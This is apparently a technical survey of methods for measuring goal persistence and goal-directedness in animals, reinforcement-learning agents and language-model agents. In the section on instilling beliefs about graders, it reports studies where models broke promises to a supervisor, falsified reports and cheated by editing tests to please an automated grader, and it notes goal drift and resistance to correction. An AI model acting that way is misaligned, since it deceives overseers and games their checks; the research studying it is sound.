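An agent's plan can change from one move to the next while its goal stays the same. A mouse that finds its usual corridor blocked can look for another route to the cheese. To measure whether an agent keeps to its goal, an evaluator can observe it over a long run, set it back, tempt it with something else, or put it in an unfamiliar setting. An agent may do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so each test needs its own score.

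| Persistence | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Through time | Watch a long run without interfering | How much better the moves fit a model that may switch goals than one that may not (lower is more persistent) |
| After a setback | Move the agent off course or undo its work | How often it returns to the goal, corrected for chance |
| Against distraction | Add an attractive object that is useless for the goal | How much more often it visits that spot than when the object is absent (lower is more persistent) |
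| In a new setting | Separate the goal from whatever accompanied it in training | How often it reaches the original goal, corrected for chance |

### Through time

In its basic form, the agent-or-device comparison assumes that an agent has one goal for the whole run. Orseau and colleagues relaxed this with a switching prior. At step $t$, the modelled agent changes its goal with probability $1/(t+1)$ and keeps it with probability $t/(t+1)$. The probability that it never switches in $t$ steps is therefore

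$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdots\frac{t}{t+1}=\frac{1}{t+1}$$

The assumed probability of switching goals falls slowly, so allowing for switches adds little to the negative log likelihood of an agent that keeps to one goal. The increase is at most $\log(t+1)$, or about 4.2 after 66 steps. An actual switch adds about $\log(t+1)$ plus the log of the number of goals, which comes to 4.4 for a switch at step 20 among four balloons.

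Orseau and colleagues tried this on a path where the triangle seems to head for the magenta balloon, then turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. The negative log likelihood is 64.5 for a device, 30.3 for an agent that may switch goals and 92.1 for an agent that may not. An evaluator who left out the switching prior would conclude that the triangle had no goal, whereas including it makes the triangle almost certainly an agent.

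Subtracting 30.3 from 92.1 gives a switching score of 61.8 for this path. An agent that kept to one goal would score about zero, and on the other paths the option to switch made little difference. The calculation also gives the probability of each goal at every step, but it can show only roughly when a switch happened, because after the triangle turned round, its moves were consistent with heading for any of several balloons until it had passed the entrance to a corridor.

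The score depends on how the evaluator divides up the goals. In one of the grids that Arghal and colleagues gave to GPT-OSS-20B, the agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach the goal square, and it succeeded in every run. An evaluator who listed the key, the door and the goal square as three separate goals would count two goal switches per run, although the agent never stopped pursuing the task.

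### After a setback

A simple setback is to pick up the mouse partway through a run, put it down somewhere else and see whether it still gets to the cheese. Some mice will get there by luck, so the evaluator also needs to know how often a policy that ignores the cheese would reach it from the same places. The return score is

$$\frac{\text{observed return rate}-\text{chance rate}}{1-\text{chance rate}}$$

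Suppose the mouse returns 80 times in 100 and chance would produce 50 returns. The score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A mouse that always returns scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A hundred runs give only a rough estimate. Even if we know the chance rate exactly, the 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.76.

The chance rate depends on which goal-free policy the evaluator picks. If a mouse that follows the right-hand wall would return 70 times, the same 80 returns score only 0.33. Using the most successful reflex the evaluator can think of is safer than using a random walk.

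A mouse that fails to return may still have the same goal but not know the way. Langosco and colleagues applied the agent-or-device comparison to this problem, using paths they generated in a small grid. They tested two policies that missed the goal, only one of which was competently pursuing something. That policy went reliably to the place where the goal used to be, and its probability of being an agent was above 99.9%. The other had memorised a route from a fixed start and moved at random when it started elsewhere, and its probability was about 7%.

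Another kind of setback destroys work already done. Everitt and colleagues asked language models to build a tower from 15 blocks, and the tower fell when it reached a preset height. The model could then give up or start again. Average tower height ranked the models in nearly the same order as capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD), which measures how fully a model uses its abilities, with the Gemini models as the exception.

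The agreement is some evidence that rebuilding reflects a general tendency in a model rather than a quirk of one task. But average height also depends on how well a model stacks blocks, so a clumsy model that keeps trying could rank below a skilled one that quits. Counting how often each model starts rebuilding would measure persistence more directly.

### Against distraction

The useless key that attracted GPT-OSS-20B in some of Arghal and colleagues' grids is a test of distraction. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal. The key added a few steps but rarely kept the agent from the goal, so an evaluator who counted only arrivals would have almost entirely missed the distraction.

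Of the agent's non-optimal moves, 75% went towards the key, but some would have done so by chance. If half of non-optimal moves would go that way by chance, the corrected figure is 0.5. Similarly, an evaluator should compare the 17% pickup rate with how often the agent crosses the same square when the key isn't there.

Arghal and colleagues tested the agent on grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a key, and on matched grids without the key. The agent preferred the route with the key, but this doesn't count against its persistence because the other route was no shorter. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without. With about 100 pairs of runs, that gap could easily be due to chance.

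Not every change disrupted the agent. Swapping the start and the goal affected it no more than rotating or reflecting the grid did. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the key attracts the agent because keys usually mean progress in games. If so, evaluators have to consider an agent's training when choosing distractors, because an object that distracts one agent may not distract another.

Everitt and colleagues included both setbacks and distractions in one of their block tasks. Each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each status update had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant excerpt from Wikipedia. This makes the task harder, but scoring how an agent handles setbacks and distractions separately would require some runs with only the random actions and others with only the excerpts.

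### In a new setting

Only some new settings can reveal goal misgeneralisation. It cannot show up in a maze that Abdel Sadek and colleagues call non-distinguishing, where every policy that is best for reaching the corner is also best for reaching the cheese.

Much of an agent's apparent persistence can be due to chance here too. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the displaced-coin experiment in *CoinRun* on 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Corrected for this baseline, the agent's score is 0.08, and even that may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

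Their own method infers two possible reward functions from images of the new levels, asks a person which one is right, and trains the agent further on the answer. That agent got 71.70% of the coins, for a corrected score of 0.36. Because it had trained in the new setting, its score measures how well the method repairs the goal rather than how well the agent kept its original one.

An agent that scores low on reaching the coin may still keep to another goal. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall of CoinRun permeable. The agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times, so "move right" describes its goal better than "go to the wall". The critic, the part of the system that estimates how good a situation is, gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different stand-in for the coin from the part that chooses actions.

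An agent sometimes pursues a means to its goal as if it were the goal itself. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests were twice as common as keys in training. When keys were instead twice as common as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless.

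Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to prevent such failures by training on the mazes where the agent's regret is highest. If a mouse ignores the cheese, this method keeps giving it mazes with the cheese away from the corner. They proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, the policy is within the same margin of optimal on any mix of mazes from the training space. Actual training only partly reaches this ideal, and in their experiments it reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always remove it. The method also requires a simulator that can produce mazes that expose the failure and a reward that is correct in them.

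An agent's old goals can survive further training. Brown and Young found that when two successive training goals shared a feature, such as a shape, the agent came to value that feature more and valued the second goal's new feature much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two goals could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

### Drift over long runs

Language-model agents usually get their goal from written instructions and have many chances to depart from it during a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this departure goal drift. Their agents managed a simulated portfolio with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The agents then received emails and news articles that pushed for the opposite goal but did not order them to switch.

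The main score for goal drift compares a run without pressure to a run under pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its available money into goal-aligned stocks in the first run and 60% in the second, its drift is 0.2. A second score measures inaction, when the agent fails to sell stocks that no longer suit the goal.

When the goal was stated plainly, drift over 30 steps ranged across four models from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agents that this was their only goal removed most of the drift. In a harder test, the agents pursued profits for a while as a means to cutting emissions, and were then meant to switch back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift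 through action.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with later models and changed the score. When all the money is invested, the new score is the share currently in the wrong stocks, so an agent can improve its score by correcting earlier purchases. Suppose an agent receives one unit of money in each of ten quarters. It buys the wrong stocks for five quarters, then sells them and buys only the right ones. If prices stay the same, the agent invests 15 units in total, including the five from the sale, and 10 of them go to the right stocks. The older score is therefore 0.33 against a perfect baseline, while the newer score is 0 from the sixth quarter on. The older score suits an evaluator who cares about damage done along the way, and the newer one suits an evaluator who wants to know whether the agent has returned to its goal.

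Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift. Menon and colleagues then let each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several models that had been steady continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. All the takeovers continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Such takeovers had quite a different effect in a simulated emergency room, where drift was measured as the share of patient pairs in the wrong order.

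Some apparent drift was confusion about the instructions. GPT-5-mini kept perfectly to the goal only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the agent already held. Drift also depends on the direction of the pressure. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy but resisted pressure to compromise either. Averaging drift over both directions would hide this difference.

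### Repetition that looks like persistence

An agent that repeats the same behavior can get a high persistence score without pursuing anything. Armstrong and colleagues show their CoinRun agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it. If persistence were measured by how long an agent keeps trying, this agent would score extremely high.

Everitt and colleagues let language models measure a block as often as they liked. Each reading was noisy, so the number of readings could serve as a sign of persistence. But the weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the measurement command. The researchers reported the median count, which limits the influence of a few such runs, and they acknowledge that the test can't show whether a model repeats a measurement out of habit or deliberation.

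Low drift is open to the same doubt. Arike and colleagues point out that an agent under pressure can keep to its goal by copying its earlier trades. Copying no longer works when the agent has to switch back from profits to emissions, which is where they found most of the drift. To test whether copying caused the drift, they replaced the agents' earlier responses with random strings. Drift rose as these strings accumulated. An equally long filler message produced much less drift in nearly every case, so the length of the run was not the main cause. They call the evidence for copying only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

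Menon and colleagues demonstrated this confusion by changing the instructions from profits to emissions partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits, so their persistence scores would be nearly perfect if measured against the old goal and very low if measured against the new one. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched to the new goal.

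Boddy and Joseph define a persistent agent as one that adapts its strategy when its first approach fails. An evaluator can test for this by making the usual action useless while leaving another way to reach the goal, then counting the different routes the agent tries. A mouse that pushes 20 times at a closed door has tried only one route, fewer than a mouse that tries five corridors. This count underrates agents when repetition is sensible, as it is with noisy measurements. Devaluation, which makes the outcome itself worthless, distinguishes habit from goal-directed action more directly.

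### When giving up is rational

Giving up lowers every score in this section, but it is often the right decision. If another attempt would succeed with probability $p$, success is worth $V$, and the attempt uses resources worth $c$, trying again is worthwhile only if $pV>c$.

Failures also provide information about $p$. Suppose an agent starts out regarding every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ failures, it estimates the next attempt's chance of success as $1/(n+2)$. If success earns a reward of 10 and each attempt carries a penalty of 1, the agent should make eight attempts, is indifferent about a ninth, and should then stop. An evaluator who gave more credit for a twentieth attempt would be rewarding bad judgement. The falling tower raises this problem because a tower that has collapsed once may well collapse again. The anagram tests that psychologists use to measure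 human persistence raise it too, because some of the sets of letters make no word.

The benefit of continuing can also shrink without any failure. In the block-measuring task, the noise in a reading was 10% of the block's height, so for an 8 cm block the typical error is 0.8 cm after one reading, 0.4 cm after four and 0.2 cm after 16. The second reading reduces the error by 0.23 cm and the hundredth by only 0.0004 cm, so even a tiny penalty per reading justifies stopping well before the hundredth.

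But the models in that study often stopped measuring too soon. All of them took fewer readings per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, and most then built worse towers than they could have. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model with that background goal might be making a reasonable trade-off, but it would still be less persistent in pursuing the goal in its instructions.

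To judge whether an agent was right to give up, the evaluator also has to compare the value of stopping with the value of going on. In Brown and Young's mazes, each move gave a reward of −0.1, reaching the object gave 1, and a run ended after 200 moves. A mouse 30 moves from the object would end up with −1.9 by going there and −20 by standing still for the whole run, so going there was better even though the total was negative.

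The person who set a goal can also withdraw it. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction. An evaluator should therefore score responses to legitimate changes of instruction separately from responses to outside pressure, and count switching promptly to the new goal as a success.

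## Testing whether behaviour follows changed outcomes

A mouse that runs to the cheese every time may want the cheese, or it may be repeating a route that was rewarded before. An evaluator can test this by making the cheese worthless and seeing whether the mouse still runs to it. Psychologists have tested animals this way since the early 1980s. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* explains that psychologists call an action goal-directed when it depends on both knowledge of what the action causes and the current value of that outcome. One standard test changes the outcome's value, and another changes the causal link between action and outcome.

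### Devaluation and contingency degradation

Outcome devaluation changes how much an animal or agent values an outcome. In 1981 the psychologists Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then used injections to make them ill after they ate the pellets. The rats came to dislike the pellets and also pressed the lever less.

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical version with two actions. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for a sugar solution. The experimenter then lets the rat have one of these foods until it is full, and tests how often it performs each action. Neither action produces food during the test, so the rat can't discover by trial and error that one of the actions has become less rewarding. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) point out in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*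 that the second action controls for a general loss of motivation, which would reduce both actions alike.

A simple index compares the two response rates:

$$\text{devaluation index}=\frac{\text{valued}-\text{devalued}}{\text{valued}+\text{devalued}}$$

For example, a rat that makes 20 responses a minute for the valued food and 5 for the devalued one scores (20 − 5)/25, or 0.6. A rat that ignores the change scores 0. If the first rat favoured the chain before devaluation, with 12 pulls to 8 presses, its index was 0.2 then, so devaluation accounts for only 0.4 of the 0.6.

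Contingency degradation leaves the food as attractive as before but stops the action from affecting whether the food arrives. Suppose a rat gets a pellet with probability 0.1 in each second that it presses a lever, and none otherwise. The experimenter then starts giving free pellets with the same probability in each second without a press. Pressing no longer improves the rat's chance of getting a pellet, so a rat that tracks what its actions cause will press less. Formal causal definitions of agency also depend on what a system would do if its actions had different effects. But devaluation is the cleaner test of planning, because a rat without any knowledge of causes could slowly learn that waiting brings as many pellets as pressing.

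A score near 0 doesn't always indicate a habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats responded to devaluation after 16 training sessions but not after 31, which fits the usual view that long practice turns actions into habits. But rats with two or eight sessions didn't respond to devaluation either, and they may not yet have learned which outcome the lever produced. An evaluator should therefore repeat the test at several stages of training.

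### Why a model-free learner fails at first

Suppose a maze has cheese at the end of the left corridor and nuts at the end of the right one, and each food is worth 1. After training, a model-free mouse has stored a value of 1 for going left and 1 for going right. A model-based mouse has stored which food each corridor leads to and what each food is worth.

Outside the maze, the evaluator now makes the cheese worthless. The model-based mouse changes the value of cheese to 0. At its next choice, it works out that going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 1, so it goes right. The model-free mouse may dislike the cheese just as much, but nothing connects this dislike to its stored value for going left. Its stored values for left and right are both still 1, so it chooses each corridor half the time, which gives an index of 0.

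If both corridors are empty during the test, the two stored values fall together and the index stays near 0. If the worthless cheese is still there, the model-free mouse gradually lowers its stored value for going left. With a learning rate of 0.2, each visit removes a fifth of that value, leaving 0.51 after three visits and 0.11 after ten. The mouse then passes the test by relearning, so its first choices after the change are the best evidence of whether it predicts outcomes.

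Researchers usually stop a reinforcement-learning agent's learning before they test it, and many agents can't observe their reward. If an evaluator changes such an agent's reward function, its behaviour will stay the same because it can't detect the change. The agent needs an input that shows what each outcome is currently worth. But if it had that input throughout training, it could have learned a rule that maps the input directly to the right action.

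### The two-step task

Devaluation usually provides one informative change per animal. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) used a task that provides a small change on almost every trial. Seventeen people each played about 200 trials. On each trial, they first chose between two symbols, A and B. A led to one coloured screen (say, red) 70% of the time and to another (blue) 30% of the time, and B did the reverse. On each screen they chose between two more options, whose chances of paying money drifted slowly.

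The most revealing trials are those where a rare transition leads to a reward. For example, suppose a player values both screens at 0.5, chooses A, lands on blue and wins. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of blue rises to 0.6. A model-based player then calculates

$$A: 0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.6=0.53 \qquad B: 0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.6=0.57$$

and tends to switch to B, the more reliable way to reach blue. A model-free player simply raises the stored value of A from 0.5 to 0.6 and tends to choose A again.

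The two strategies therefore predict different chances of repeating the first choice. The percentages here are invented to show the pattern:

| Previous trial | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 80% | 80% |
| Rare transition, reward | 80% | 20% |
| Common transition, no reward | 20% | 20% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 20% | 80% |

Researchers turn this pattern into a score with a logistic regression:

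$$\log\frac{P(\text{repeat})}{1-P(\text{repeat})}=\beta_0+\beta_1R+\beta_2T+\beta_3RT$$

where $R$ is 1 after a reward and −1 otherwise, and $T$ is 1 after a common transition and −1 after a rare one. The weight $\beta_3$ is the model-based score. In the table it is 1.39 for the model-based player and 0 for the model-free one, while $\beta_1$, the plain effect of reward, is the other way round.

Daw and colleagues found both effects. The effect of reward was clearly positive in 14 of the 17 people, and $\beta_3$ was clearly positive in 10. They also fitted a mixed model, in which a weight $w$ runs from 0 for purely model-free choice to 1 for purely model-based choice. The median weight was 0.39. In the example above, a player with that weight would favour A, and a player would need a weight above about 0.71 to favour B. Estimates vary between groups, and *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal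 activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* reports a mean of 0.63. In the same study, weights estimated from the choices of simulated players correlated 0.82 with the players' true weights.

Researchers have since given the task to language models. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) concluded that GPT-3 took a deliberate, model-based approach, and *CogBench* (2024) uses the task to score the "model-basedness" of language models.

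### A model-free algorithm produces a model-based pattern

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a recurrent neural network on a version of the task. They used a model-free algorithm over many episodes, in which the more rewarding second state kept changing. They then froze the network's weights. The network could still adapt during a test because it received its last action and reward as inputs and carried an internal state from one trial to the next.

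The frozen network produced the model-based pattern in all eight training runs. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) found the same pattern in a precursor of this experiment, and performance fell to chance when the network did not receive the reward as an input. As in Sokoban, model-free training produced behaviour that looks like planning. However, the 2016 paper cautioned that the pattern has other possible explanations, citing Akam and colleagues.

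### Habits that imitate planning

Akam and colleagues simulated agents whose methods they knew and found that planning hardly helps in the original task. Their model-based agent won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free agent on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no advantage for planning. Training a network only for reward on this task would therefore do little to encourage planning.

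Akam and colleagues made planning more worthwhile by raising the probability of common transitions to 80%, removing the second choice, and giving one state an 80% chance of reward and the other 20%, occasionally swapping the two. The model-based agent was then rewarded 64.9% of the time and the model-free agent 59.4%, but the changes also made the score less trustworthy.

The simple model-free agent now had a positive $\beta_3$, although it ignored transitions. When this agent strongly prefers A, A is usually the correct choice, and the agent will probably choose it again whatever happens. Correct choices lead more often to rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare ones. The agent therefore repeats its choice most often after the same events that a planner does. Adding a regression term for whether the choice was correct removed this false effect.

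A more elaborate habit survived the correction. If A usually leads to red and B to blue, an agent can follow four fixed rules:

- after a reward in red, choose A
- after a reward in blue, choose B
- after no reward in red, choose B
- after no reward in blue, choose A.

These rules reproduce the model-based column of the table. For example, an agent that chose A, landed on blue and won will switch to B. Akam and colleagues showed that model-free learning can acquire the rules by treating the last result as a cue, without working out where an action leads. Checking the influence of earlier trials distinguishes such an agent from a planner, because only the last trial affects its choice, whereas the influence of earlier trials on a planner fades gradually. Wang and colleagues made this check and found that their network did use earlier trials.

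But another habit also passes that check. A "latent-state" agent keeps estimating which state currently gives more reward and has a fixed response for each possibility. If it starts undecided, one reward in red raises its confidence that red is better to 80%, and a second raises it to 94% (ignoring the small chance of a swap). It then chooses A because red is probably better, without calculating what A will lead to. This agent won about as often as the planner, and its regression results looked very similar. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting both models to the full sequence of choices and comparing the likelihoods.

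Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, made this comparison for networks like Wang's. The latent-state model matched the networks' choice probabilities from trial to trial, and the model-based one did not. The match became closer with more training. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* reached a similar conclusion by plotting the change in a network's preference on each trial against its preference before that trial. The changes resembled those of an agent that infers the hidden state by Bayes' rule, with small deviations that depended on the network's earlier inputs. The 2018 result is therefore good evidence that the network learned the structure of the task, but weak evidence that it planned.

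The same doubt applies to the scores for language models. A positive $\beta_3$ shows that an agent takes account of where a reward came from, but a habit can do that too. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task that makes such habits fail by occasionally reversing the transitions. Once A usually leads to blue, the rule "after a reward in blue, choose B" picks the wrong action, while a planner that has noticed the reversal chooses A.

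Even this repair may not work for an agent that has practised with reversals. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) trained a network for 16,000 episodes of 100 trials on a task where the transitions could switch, and an extra input indicated which setting was active. The network had two pathways. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* notes that the one training pushed towards simple habits showed the model-free pattern, while the other showed the model-based pattern. With only two settings and a signal for each, this second pathway could have learned a separate set of four rules for each setting. An evaluator could test this by adding a setting that never occurred in training, such as one where both actions usually lead to red.

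### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

An evaluator can use text to change a language model's beliefs about outcomes without changing the outcomes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether models pursue high scores from the automated grader of their answers or what users and developers want. The two goals usually lead to the same behaviour, because graders mostly reward what developers intend.

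Telling a model what its grader prefers doesn't work well, because the model may not believe the claim or may realise it is being tested. One model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward this. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models further on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described each party's preferences. The documents never showed how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

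They taught one copy of a model that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite, and taught a second copy the reverse. The opposition matters because a model that hears only about the grader may infer that users want the same thing. The score is

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model's work has feature $f$. In the first term the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the other party $D$ wants its opposite, and in the second term they swap. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

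The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies this to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the early to the late stages, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The growth was clear in some tests but uncertain in others.

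In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Training stage | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

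Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and 68 at the late stage. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on whether it believed its grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. All this evidence comes from a single training run.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party the copy was trained to please. In three other tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy, which had still moved towards users compared with the original model. Even so, changes in the gap are more reliable than its absolute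 size.

They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For one style of code, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. These models seem to have learned something broader than a habit of editing test files, because that habit alone would give them no reason to change their coding style to suit the grader.

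In animal-learning terms, this experiment resembles contingency degradation more than devaluation, because it changes which action earns the grader's approval but not the value of that approval. It therefore can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A closer counterpart to devaluation would convince the model that the grader's scores no longer affect any of its other goals. A model that sought approval only as a means should then stop seeking it.

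A gap near zero is also hard to interpret with a new model, because it could mean that the model doesn't follow its grader or that the training failed to change its beliefs. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and some models could state the new facts when asked but did not always recall them during a task. Experimenters who devalue food can check whether the rat still eats it, and an evaluator needs a similar check that the model uses its new beliefs when it acts.

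## Causal definitions of agents and intentions

Devaluation tests treat a change in behaviour as evidence that an agent was pursuing the devalued outcome. Some researchers go further and define agency and intention by how behaviour would change. They use causal models, which represent a system as variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a rule for how each variable depends on its causes. Researchers can then replace one of the rules in the model and calculate what would happen.

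### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

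The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3.

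The causal model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on its causes. The mechanism behind the choice is the mouse's decision rule. The mechanism behind the position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism behind getting the cheese is the probability that the cheese is on the right.

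To find out whether one mechanism affects another, the discovery algorithm changes the first, holds everything else fixed, and draws an arrow from the first to the second if the second responds. If the change puts the cheese usually on the left, a mouse that learns this will go left, so the algorithm draws an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule. If the cheese instead stays usually on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four, its best choice is also left, because it will usually slide to the right. The algorithm therefore also draws an arrow from the chance of slipping to the decision rule.

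The mouse must be able to learn about each change, so the experimenter has to keep the change in place for many runs, until the mouse's behaviour settles. Changing the conditions in a single run would not be enough if the mouse adapts only between runs.

The algorithm then checks which variables matter to the mouse for their own sake. It cuts the link between position and cheese, for example by giving the mouse cheese half the time wherever it ends up. The mouse now has no reason to respond to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means of getting cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so the algorithm has no link to cut and its arrow remains.

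The last check is to cut the link between the mouse's choice and its position. The decision rule should then stop responding to the cheese's location, because the choice no longer affects where the mouse ends up. An arrow that passes both checks identifies the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as the utility it serves.

The algorithm gives a yes-or-no answer because it draws an arrow if any change alters the decision rule. A mouse that adapts to one change in a hundred gets the same arrow as a mouse that adapts to all of them. An evaluator could report the share of changes that the mouse adapted to, but it would depend on which changes the evaluator tried. With a limited number of runs, the evaluator also needs a statistical test of whether the decision rule changed.

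Most reinforcement-learning policies are not agents by this definition once training ends. If someone swaps the effects of "left" and "right", a mouse with a frozen policy keeps acting as before. Kenton and colleagues accept this and count the training process as the agent, because retraining in the changed maze would produce a different policy. They treat thermostats the same way. If a heater started cooling the room, the thermostat would not adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. This is awkward for an evaluator assessing the policy in use, because the definition attributes agency to a process that has already finished. The frozen network that Wang and colleagues tested on the two-step task is a borderline case, because it still adapts to new reward probabilities.

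The answer also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the system. Many reinforcement-learning systems combine a critic, which predicts the reward for each action, with an actor, which picks the action the critic rates highest. The algorithm identifies the actor and the critic as two separate agents. The critic adapts when actions have different effects, but the actor responds only to the critic's ratings. Kenton and colleagues point out that a diagram with the critic as the only agent would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to influence the world. A coarser diagram that treats actor and critic as one agent correctly shows that it is.

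The algorithm provably recovers the correct diagram if, among other assumptions, agents respond optimally to every change and never switch policies without a reason. When the assumptions fail, it makes mistakes, such as classifying a person and a robot that share a goal as a single agent. Leaving out a variable can also change the result. Without the cheese in the model, the mouse's position would look like its goal.

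### Scope of agency and the intention quotient

After an accident, an investigator usually has a finished policy and can't retrain it under different conditions. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) propose modeling the environment as an MDP and comparing the agent's policy with the policies most and least likely to bring about the accident.

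Let $P_\pi(s)$ be the probability that the agent's policy leads to the event from state $s$, and let $P_{\max}(s)$ and $P_{\min}(s)$ be the highest and lowest probabilities that any allowed policy could achieve. The scope of agency $\sigma$ and the intention quotient $\rho$ are

$$\sigma(s)=P_{\max}(s)-P_{\min}(s)\qquad \rho(s)=\frac{P_\pi(s)-P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s)-P_{\min}(s)}$$

Suppose the most dangerous driving would hit a pedestrian with probability 0.9, the safest with probability 0.1, and the car's actual driving with probability 0.7. The scope of agency is 0.8 and the intention quotient is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A moment later, the car is so close to the pedestrian that its choices matter less. The scope falls to 0.2 and the quotient to 0.25.

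For a sequence of states, called a trace, the scope is a simple average, here 0.5. The quotient is an average weighted by scope, so moments when the agent had more control count for more. Here it is (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25)/1, or 0.65.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues applied this to a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing. A parked truck blocks the view and the road is slippery. The car can brake, accelerate or coast, and the model has about 120,000 states. They excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because comparing the car with an unreasonably cautious driver would be unfair. They count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, but only if the scope is at least 0.5.

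On the original trace, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope was only 0.18, so the result was inconclusive. The car had behaved almost as if it were trying to hit the pedestrian, but no policy could have changed the outcome much on that road.

The researchers therefore generated counterfactual traces, which also end in a collision but under different conditions. They varied where the road was slippery and by how much, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. They added these traces five at a time:

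| Traces, including the original | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

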